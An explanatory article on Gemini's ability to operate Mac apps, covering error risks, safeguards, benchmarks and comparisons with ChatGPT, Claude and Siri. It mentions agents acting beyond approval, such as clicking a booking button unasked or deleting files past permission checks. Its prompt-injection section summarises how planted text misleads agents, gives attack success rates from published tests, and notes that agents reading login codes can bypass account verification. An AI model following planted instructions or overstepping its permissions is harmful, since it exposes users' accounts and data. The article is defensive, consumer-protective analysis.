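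Gemini opens the first PDF and finds a delivery address in Denver and a weight of 12 pounds 8 ounces. It switches to the browser, clicks the weight box and types 12.5, because the form takes pounds as a decimal. It then fills in the address, does the same for the other two parcels, requests the quote and reports the price.

| Step | What could go wrong | Where the owner can catch it |
|---|---|---|
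| Reading a PDF | Gemini takes the billing address instead of the delivery address | On the form, by comparing it with the PDF |
| Converting the weight | Gemini turns 12 pounds 8 ounces into 12.8 pounds | On the form, by comparing it with the PDF |
| Filling in the form | Gemini puts one parcel's weight with another's address | In the live preview or on the completed form |
| Requesting the quote | Gemini presses a button that books the delivery | In a request for approval, if Gemini makes one |
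| Reporting the price | Gemini leaves out a surcharge | On the courier's results page |

The first two errors are the hardest to notice because the loop is good at revealing failed clicks but not wrong information. If Gemini has misread the weight as 12.8, the next image shows 12.8 in the box, as intended, and the website accepts the number.

Mistakes in a quote do little harm because nobody has paid yet. A wrong weight becomes a problem when the owner books a delivery at that price and the courier weighs the parcel. By the time the quote appears, however, Google has already received the customers' addresses in the images of the PDFs, and Gemini has sent them to the courier's website.

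The owner's best protection is to ask Gemini to stop and list each parcel's address and weight before it submits the form. Checking three parcels takes a minute, but checking 200 could take most of the time Gemini saved. An owner who checked only a sample would have to accept some errors in the rest.

### The safeguards

Deutscher quotes Friedman's statement in the announcement that "privacy and safety are built in". Google lets users watch Gemini work, interrupt it and have some control over what it can do, and each of these helps with a different kind of mistake.

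#### The background window

According to *Google Gemini* (Nicolas, 2026), Gemini works in a sealed-off window in the background, so the user can keep using the mouse and keyboard. For example, Gemini can work in Blender without taking the cursor from a user who is typing an email.

Although Gemini works in a separate background window, any message it sends reaches a real person, and any file it deletes is gone from the real folder. The work is also easier to forget because it happens out of sight.

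#### Preview, pause and stop

The chat shows a live preview of the background window. The user can pause or stop the task, or give Gemini feedback while it works. In the shipping example, an owner who saw the wrong address could tell Gemini to correct it before requesting the quote.

Pausing Gemini works as a safeguard only while somebody is watching. Google markets Gemini's ability to operate other apps as a way for users to do something else during a dull job, and few people will watch dozens of clicks to catch one bad one. Pausing also cannot undo an action that Gemini has already taken.

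*AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that Gemini backs up files during a task, but that the backups expire within 24 hours or when the user sends a new prompt. The article summarises Google's documentation, so the details may not be exact. If they are right, users should check the changed files before sending another prompt, because doing so could remove the backups needed to undo the changes.

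#### The choice of apps

The user decides which apps Gemini may operate. For the shipping quote, it needs only a browser and a PDF viewer. If it cannot use Mail or Messages, a mistake in the browser is much less likely to affect the user's private conversations.

A browser is a large exception, though, because it can be logged in to the user's email, bank, shops and work accounts all at once. Letting Gemini use the browser for a courier's website could therefore also give it access to those accounts. A separate browser with no saved logins would be safer for this kind of task.

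Letting Gemini operate Messages would also give it much of what the unreleased iMessage integration was supposed to offer, since it could read conversations on the screen and type replies. Cross reports Google's warning that Gemini can read login codes in messaging and desktop apps. Many services send these codes to confirm that the account's owner is the one logging in, so an agent that can see both the code and the login page can get past that check.

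According to Cross, choosing "Always allow" for an app lets Gemini use it in later tasks too. This is convenient for Blender but unwise for a browser or an email program. A user who approves apps one at a time over several weeks could give Gemini access to most of the Mac without deciding to.

Google's app enforces its own list, and users can also set limits in macOS 27.3 that would hold even if that list failed. Nicolas cites Bloomberg's reporting that Apple's new rules mean more work for people who use outside agents, but in this case the extra work gives them a second layer of protection.

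Google may also offer much broader access. In October, the AI news site TestingCatalog found a planned setting that would let Gemini read, change or delete any file on the Mac, including other people's, and act through apps such as Mail without asking each time. *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the setting as part of "Additional sandbox options". Reports on the November release do not mention it, so it may not have reached users.

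#### Approval of key actions

Gemini asks for approval before "key actions", but Google's announcement doesn't define the term. The setting that TestingCatalog found suggests what it may cover. Even with full access, Gemini would ask before buying something, creating an account, accepting legal terms or changing sensitive information about the user.

According to Google's developer guide, the model marks actions that need confirmation, such as accepting cookies, and the app must then get the user's approval before carrying them out. If the Mac app works the same way, whether the user is asked depends on the model identifying the action as risky. For example, a "Continue" button might book a delivery, but Gemini could treat it as a step towards getting a quote and click it without asking.

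Asking for approval also does little to prevent wrong information. When Gemini asks to submit a shipping form, the owner learns what it is about to do, but Gemini needs no permission to type 12.8 instead of 12.5. People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, so asking more often would not necessarily make the feature safer.

### Who can use it

At launch, computer use was available only in the US and only to subscribers. Nicolas gave no date for Germany.

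| Condition | Requirement at launch |
|---|---|
| Plan | Google AI Plus, Pro or Ultra |
| Country | United States |
| Language | English |
| Age | Almost certainly 18 or over |
| Account | Probably a personal Google Account |
| Computer | A Mac with the Gemini app |

The age limit is an inference from Google's desktop page, which limits "selected features" to adults. The account type is also an inference, because Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra are consumer plans and Google did not mention computer use on its help page for the app in late November. Deutscher suggests that business features could come later.

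Computer use requires only Plus, so it was available to far more people at launch than Gemini Spark, whose beta required Ultra. It is still more restricted than Spark, which is now called Tasks.

The wider access brings in people with less experience of agents. Early Ultra subscribers had paid a lot to try an experimental product and probably expected problems, but someone who subscribed to Plus for higher limits in ordinary chats may not know how much the Accessibility permission allows the app to do.

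### How well it works

No one appears to have published an independent test of computer use in the Mac app in the two weeks after its release. Google does not appear to have published a success rate for the feature or named the model behind it.

Google's first model made for this work was Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, released in October 2025 and designed mainly for browsers. In one demonstration described by 9to5Google, Google asked it to copy the details of pets in California from a sign-up page into a spa's customer records and then book an appointment. This resembles the shipping task, but both halves took place on websites.

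Google later built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer* reported. In June 2026, Google recommended that model to developers for computer use, according to a copy of its guide on Tech Dev Notes (2026). The Mac app may also use Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

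#### Benchmarks

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use* (2025) lists the three tests Google used for the first model. Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager give an agent tasks on websites, and AndroidWorld gives it tasks in phone apps. None involves a desktop program, so even a high score would be weak evidence that the model could use Blender or work with a folder of PDFs.

The best-known test of AI agents on desktop computers is OSWorld, which researchers led by Tianbao Xie introduced in 2024. It has 369 tasks in real programs, mostly on Linux, such as correcting a spreadsheet or editing an image. A script checks whether the agent reached the right result. People completed about 72% of the tasks.

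In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 model scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. By this measure, an agent with that score can be as good as a person at short desktop tasks, though it still fails about one in four. AI models have improved quickly since then, so the best agents probably score higher now.

macOSWorld, a 2025 test on actual Macs, has 202 tasks, many in Mac-only programs. The best agents at the time completed a little over 30% of them. That result is too old to be strong evidence of how well Gemini performs in late 2026, but it suggests that skill on Linux or on websites does not carry over completely to Mac apps.

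These tests usually check only the final result, though users also care about side effects. In the shipping example, a script might confirm that the form contained the right weight but fail to detect that Gemini had also closed an unsaved document.

### Prompt injection

Unlike the accidental errors above, prompt injection is a deliberate attack in which someone plants text that passes for the user's instructions. AI models are vulnerable to it because they receive the user's request and the contents of the screen together, and have no completely reliable way to tell which words are instructions they should follow.

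#### Why an agent has more to lose

If planted text misleads a chatbot that can only answer questions, the user gets a bad answer, but an agent can act on the text. The possible damage increases with what the agent can reach. Files give it private information, logged-in accounts let it act in the user's name, and apps such as Mail let it send information out.

Computer use often combines all of these. In the shipping example, Gemini reads PDFs that may have come from customers and a website the owner doesn't control, and the browser it uses may be logged in to the shop's email. The invoice and the form look ordinary to the owner, who may have no reason to suspect either.

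According to Cross, Google's documentation warns that text in one app could lead Gemini to act in another. It also describes code editors and developer tools as riskier than other programs because they can run commands that change files across the Mac. Most people don't need to give Gemini access to those programs.

#### What Google does about it

Google has warned that websites can contain hidden traps for AI agents, according to Search Engine Journal. Google offers developers adjustable safety policies and a tool that scans each screenshot for hidden instructions, according to its guide. The scanning is off until a developer turns it on.

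Google has not said whether the scanning is on in its own Mac app. It would be surprising if Google sold the protection to others but left it out of its own consumer product, but users cannot check. The app's other defences are the limits on which apps Gemini may use and its requests for approval. Both can stop a harmful action even after planted text has fooled the model.

#### How often attacks succeed

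The best-known measurements cover similar agents from other companies, not Gemini on a Mac. Their results vary widely with the agent, its defences and the number of tries an attacker gets.

In 2025 Ivan Evtimov and colleagues at Meta built WASP, a test in which an attacker plants instructions for AI agents on copies of a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. The attacker could do only what an ordinary user can do, such as write a post. The agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but completed what the attacker wanted in at most 17%.

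The gap between those figures is less reassuring than it seems. Many attacks failed because the agents weren't capable enough to complete them, rather than because they recognised the trick. Agents have become much more capable since then, so fewer attacks would probably fail for that reason now.

RedTeamCUA, another test from 2025, is closer to the Mac feature because it combines websites with a desktop computer. Zeyi Liao and colleagues at Ohio State University ran 864 cases in which text planted on a website was meant to make an agent cause harm there or on the computer. In their main experiment, they started each agent at the page containing the text. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did what the attacker wanted in 42.9% of cases, compared with 7.6% for OpenAI's Operator, the most resistant agent they tested.

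Defences can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. Anthropic tested a version of Claude for the Chrome browser on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack before releasing it in August 2025. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new protections and 11.2% with them. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it had little to gain from publishing a failure rate that high.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, show that repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. The attacker was an automated system that adapted its attempts to what had worked before. When Claude operated a computer without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the test scenarios without the safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

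An attacker is unlikely to design 200 attempts for one ordinary Mac user, but can place the same text where many agents will read it. If 100,000 agents read a page and the attack works on 1% of them, it affects 1,000 people. A failure rate that would be excellent on most tests can therefore be too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

#### Whether to use it

AppleInsider's *Gemini can now control Mac apps, but you still shouldn't let it* (2026) argues that the security risks make handing over control a bad idea. That is sound advice for a browser logged in to email and a bank, especially if Gemini will be reading files or websites from strangers. It seems too strict for colour-grading copies of photos in a single design program, where Gemini reads little from outsiders and the user can discard a bad result.

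The shipping quote falls between the two. The owner could make it reasonably safe by giving Gemini copies of the PDFs, using a browser with no saved logins and choosing to allow each app only once. The owner would then compare the form with the orders and book the delivery personally.

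## Gemini on Windows, ChatGPT, Claude and Siri compared

Two competitors could operate Mac apps months before Gemini. Anthropic's Claude gained the ability in March 2026, and Codex, a coding agent from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, gained it in April. In September Apple released a new Siri, built with Google's help, which also acts in other apps but does so differently.

### How late Google was

OpenAI announced a Mac app for ChatGPT on 13 May 2024 and opened it to everyone on 25 June. Anthropic released a test version of Claude for Mac and Windows on 31 October 2024. Google launched its Mac app on 15 April 2026, almost two years after ChatGPT's and about a year and a half after Claude's.

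ChatGPT's app could already capture a window with its screenshot tool, which listed the open windows and needed the Screen Recording permission, according to OpenAI. A second feature, Work with Apps, used the Accessibility permission to read text directly from certain programs. It began as a test for paying users who wanted help with code, according to iClarified. OpenAI later listed Apple's TextEdit among the compatible apps. From a terminal, where programmers type commands, ChatGPT received the last 200 lines, usually more than fits on the screen. Gemini could read beyond the visible part of a window only on web pages.

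Google was further behind in letting its assistant act. Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent that works on the user's files, in January 2026, and in March it let Claude click and type in other programs. Thurrott's *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Control a Mac and Complete Tasks* quotes the company's explanation that Claude first looks for a direct connection to a service, such as Slack or Google Calendar, and operates the screen only if there is none. This order is sensible because a direct connection passes on the exact data and doesn't depend on Claude clicking the right button.

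OpenAI released a Mac app for Codex on 2 February 2026 so that programmers could supervise several coding agents at once, as TestingCatalog reported. Around the time of Google's April release, OpenAI added computer use to Codex, at first only on the Mac. Codex could operate apps in the background while the user did something else. VentureBeat noted that Claude could not yet do this.

| Ability on a Mac | ChatGPT or Codex | Claude | Gemini |
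|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting in a desktop app | June 2024 | October 2024 | April 2026 |
| Working on local files as an agent | February 2026 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Operating other apps | April 2026 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| Operating them in the background | April 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |

Google was therefore catching up in April, mostly with features ChatGPT's app had offered since 2024. It offered computer use seven months after its first Mac app, while Anthropic took about 17 months and OpenAI almost 22. The comparison favors Google, though, because AI models were much better at operating software in 2026 than when its rivals started.

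### ChatGPT's combined app

In March 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a desktop app that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas web browser, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. It released the app on 9 July alongside ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

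The new ChatGPT desktop app runs on macOS and Windows and has three parts. Chat answers questions, Work does research and produces documents or spreadsheets, and Codex writes software. People who had the previous app can keep it as ChatGPT Classic. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* says Classic will still get new models and security fixes, but some agent features may come only to the new app.

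ChatGPT's Work is the closest equivalent of Google's Tasks. To let it operate a Mac, the user installs a plugin, grants the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, and types "@Computer" in a chat. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* also describes two plugins for working on websites. One uses the browser built into the ChatGPT app, and the other uses the user's regular Chrome, including sites where they are already signed in. The built-in browser is the better choice for a courier's website, since it presumably starts without the user's saved logins.

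#### Sharing windows and remembering work

Pressing both Command keys attaches the front window to a ChatGPT conversation, as it does in Gemini. OpenAI calls this an Appshot. It contains a screenshot and any text the window's app makes available, so ChatGPT may get the exact figures from a spreadsheet where Gemini would have to read them from a picture. If someone runs both assistants, a single press could share the same window with both unless they change one of the shortcuts.

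ChatGPT also has a feature called Computer History, which records activity in apps and websites that the user selects so that ChatGPT can later answer a request such as "Find the planning document I was working on yesterday." OpenAI leaves it off by default and tells users to pause it for sensitive work or communications unless the people involved have agreed. Google has not announced a similar feature for the Gemini Mac app.

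#### Messages

ChatGPT also connects directly to Apple's Messages app, as Google has been preparing Gemini to do. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that reads, searches and sends iMessages and ordinary texts, and asks for approval before sending each message, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026).

Approving each message protects the user from sending something by mistake, but the other people in the conversation have no say, as with window sharing.

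### Claude Cowork and computer use

Like Google's Tasks, Cowork lets the user choose which folders it can use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, it needs the user's approval to delete anything, which is a clearer rule than Google's promise to ask before "certain actions".

Computer use weakens that protection. Anthropic warns in its safety advice that in this mode Claude clicks and types "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". If the user lets Claude operate the Finder, the Mac's file manager, Claude could presumably drag a document to the Trash without the approval that Cowork normally requires.

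Anthropic also advises people not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files, such as financial documents. That advice applies equally to Gemini, even though Google's main example for its agent is making a budget from invoices.

According to Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code, its programming agent, computer use is off until the user enables it and needs the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions. At first, Claude took over much of the desktop while it worked. In September 2026, Anthropic added background windows for macOS 15 or later, which leave the pointer and keyboard free for the user. iGeeksBlog's *Claude Code can now use your Mac in the background* adds that Claude asks before it uses an app and generally waits if the user is typing.

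### The new Siri

When Google released its Mac app, journalists expected Gemini to become the basis of a new Siri in macOS 27. Google (2026) and Apple had announced on 12 January that Apple's next AI models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple presented the result, Siri AI, in June and released an English beta on 14 September. Apple says it added more languages on 26 October.

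#### Is it Gemini?

Siri AI is a different assistant from Gemini. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, told reporters, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*). Apple doesn't use the Gemini app's code either, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*.

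This and the January statement can both be true. Apple describes a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple refined its models using the outputs of Google's. Training one model on another's answers passes on some of the other model's skill without copying the model itself. "Built with Gemini" fairly describes Siri AI, but "runs on Gemini" wrongly suggests that it shares a model with Google's app.

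#### Who receives the data

Two of the five models run on the user's own device. Others run on Apple's servers, and the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple uses this model for complex reasoning and for tasks that require it to use other tools. This differs from the early reports in *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute*, which described the model Google was developing as running on Apple's servers.

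A difficult Siri request may therefore be processed in a Google data centre, but Apple designed the system, called Private Cloud Compute, so that Google cannot read the request. The user's device sends data only to server software that Apple has approved, and the server keeps none of the data after answering. Apple publishes that software so that outside researchers can check it, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections at Google's data centres over the summer.

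Google receives the request itself from the Gemini app, and users have to trust the company to follow its privacy policy. Siri's users have to trust Apple too, but the software Apple publishes gives experts a way to catch the company breaking its promise.

#### What Siri can reach

Siri AI is part of macOS, so it doesn't need the permissions that an outside app has to request. It can search the user's messages, emails and photos, and answer questions about what is on the screen. It appears in Spotlight and in the menu that opens when the user Control-clicks a file, image or text. Apple (2026) also describes a keyboard shortcut for selecting part of the screen and asking about it.

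Siri acts in other programs through commands that their developers have made available, which MacRumors calls App Actions. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) gives the example of a person viewing a sports team's website and asking Siri to add all the home games to their calendar. Siri can create the entries through the Calendar app's own command, whereas Gemini's computer use would have to open the calendar, click on each date and type in each game.

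Siri's method leaves less room for error because it runs commands instead of clicking buttons on the screen, though it can still add the wrong date. It also works only where developers have provided suitable commands. At release, Siri could send a WhatsApp message, but support for drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook was still to come. Siri would be little help with a courier's form that had no suitable commands. Gemini works by looking at the screen, so it can attempt a job in Blender whether or not Blender's developers have prepared for it.

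Apple also improved the dictation built into macOS, whose shortcomings had given people a reason to try Speak to Window. The new version turns speech into punctuated, formatted text with a model that runs on the Mac. In Apple's comparison, human judges preferred the new version 44.7% of the time and the old one 17.6% of the time. The new version requires an M3 chip or later and at least 12 GB of memory. Speak to Window may still be the better free option on an older Mac, but anyone whose Mac meets these requirements can now get tidy dictation without sending a recording to Google.

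#### Where people can use it

Siri AI works on Macs with an M1 chip or later and on the MacBook Neo. In the European Union, it is available on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes large technology companies open their platforms to competitors. Apple says regulators rejected its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. This is only Apple's side of the dispute, and the company has an interest in making the law look unreasonable.

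Siri AI is nevertheless easier for Mac users in the EU to get than Spark or computer use, because Google excluded the EU from both launches. Siri AI and Apple's other new AI features were not due to launch in China, where Apple was still working through regulatory requirements.

#### Why Google offers both

Google earns money through Apple even from people who never open the Gemini app. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for Google's technology. The companies have not disclosed the terms of the cloud arrangement (InfoQ, 2026).

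But the deal does not give Google a relationship with Siri's users. They don't need a Google account, they see Apple's name, and Google cannot learn from their requests. Apple could also replace Google as its supplier. The Gemini app lets Google sell subscriptions, connect the assistant to Gmail and Drive, and collect chats it can use for training. Gemini is also available on Android and Windows, where Siri isn't. Google has good reasons to want both the Siri deal and its own app, even though each new Siri feature gives some Mac users less need for the app.

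### The four assistants side by side

| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Shared windows, linked folders, allowed apps | Shared windows, local files, allowed apps, messages | Chosen folders, connected services, allowed apps | Messages, email, photos, the screen |
| What it can change | Text at the cursor, linked folders, allowed apps | Local files, allowed apps | Chosen folders, allowed apps | Whatever an app offers as a command |
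| Permissions for operating apps | Almost certainly Screen Recording and Accessibility | Screen Recording and Accessibility | Screen Recording and Accessibility | Probably none, as part of macOS |
| When it asks for approval | Before "key actions" | Before using an app the user hasn't allowed and before sending a message | Before using a new app and, in Cowork, before deleting | Apple's launch announcements give no general rule |
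| Price | Free app; computer use needs Google AI Plus or above | Free app; Work is for eligible accounts | Free app; computer use began on paid plans | Free on supported Macs |

Some of Apple's AI features, including image generation, have daily limits. According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), these limits are higher with most plans for iCloud+, its paid storage service. In spring 2026, Google AI Plus cost $7.99 a month in the US, compared with $20 for Claude Pro, the cheapest plan that included computer use when Anthropic first offered it. Americans can therefore try an agent on their Mac for less with Gemini than with Claude.

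The three third-party assistants use the same macOS permissions, so the Mac's own protections are not a reason to prefer one over another. Installing all three is riskier than installing one, because each app adds another company whose mistakes could affect the whole Mac. Someone who wants to compare them could test one at a time and withdraw its permissions before trying the next.

### Gemini for Windows

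Google released the Gemini app for Windows on 10 September 2026, almost five months after the Mac version. It runs on Windows 10 and 11, including PCs with Arm processors, and Alt+Space opens it over other work. *The Gemini app is now available for Windows* (Pettigrew, 2026) lists image and video generation, help with material from Gmail and Drive, and Gemini Spark, which then required a subscription.

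The main window of Gemini for Windows is "basically the website" with a side panel, according to 9to5Google's *Google brings Gemini for desktop app to Windows* (2026). The panel includes Notebooks, which the first Mac version lacked.

In September Google named three features that only the Mac app had: sharing a window with a shortcut, dictating and editing across other programs, and connecting local folders to Spark. Computer use became a fourth in November. A Windows user can give Spark a job that involves Gmail but cannot ask it to sort the Downloads folder. Google promises more such features for Windows "over time" but has given no dates.

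Windows users who want to ask about an open window can use Google's separate search app, but it also opens with Alt+Space, so anyone who installs both apps has to change one shortcut. They can use Gemini in Chrome for tasks on websites. Google brought it to US desktops in September 2025 and added auto browse, which carries out tasks on web pages, in July 2026, according to PPC Land.

The Windows release is closer to the Mac app's April version than to its September version. It opens quickly and is convenient for existing Gemini users, but it gives people who already keep Gemini in a browser tab little reason to switch.

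### How many people use them

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put its audience at 1.2 billion people a week in September. Google told investors in February 2026 that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. That figure predates the Mac app and is too old to show where Gemini stands now. It is also a monthly count, while OpenAI's is weekly. Someone who opens an assistant once a month is included in a monthly total but not in most weekly ones, so ChatGPT's lead at the time was probably larger than the figures suggest.

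Neither figure separates Mac users from people on phones or the web. Google does not appear to have published how many people have installed its Mac app or still use it.
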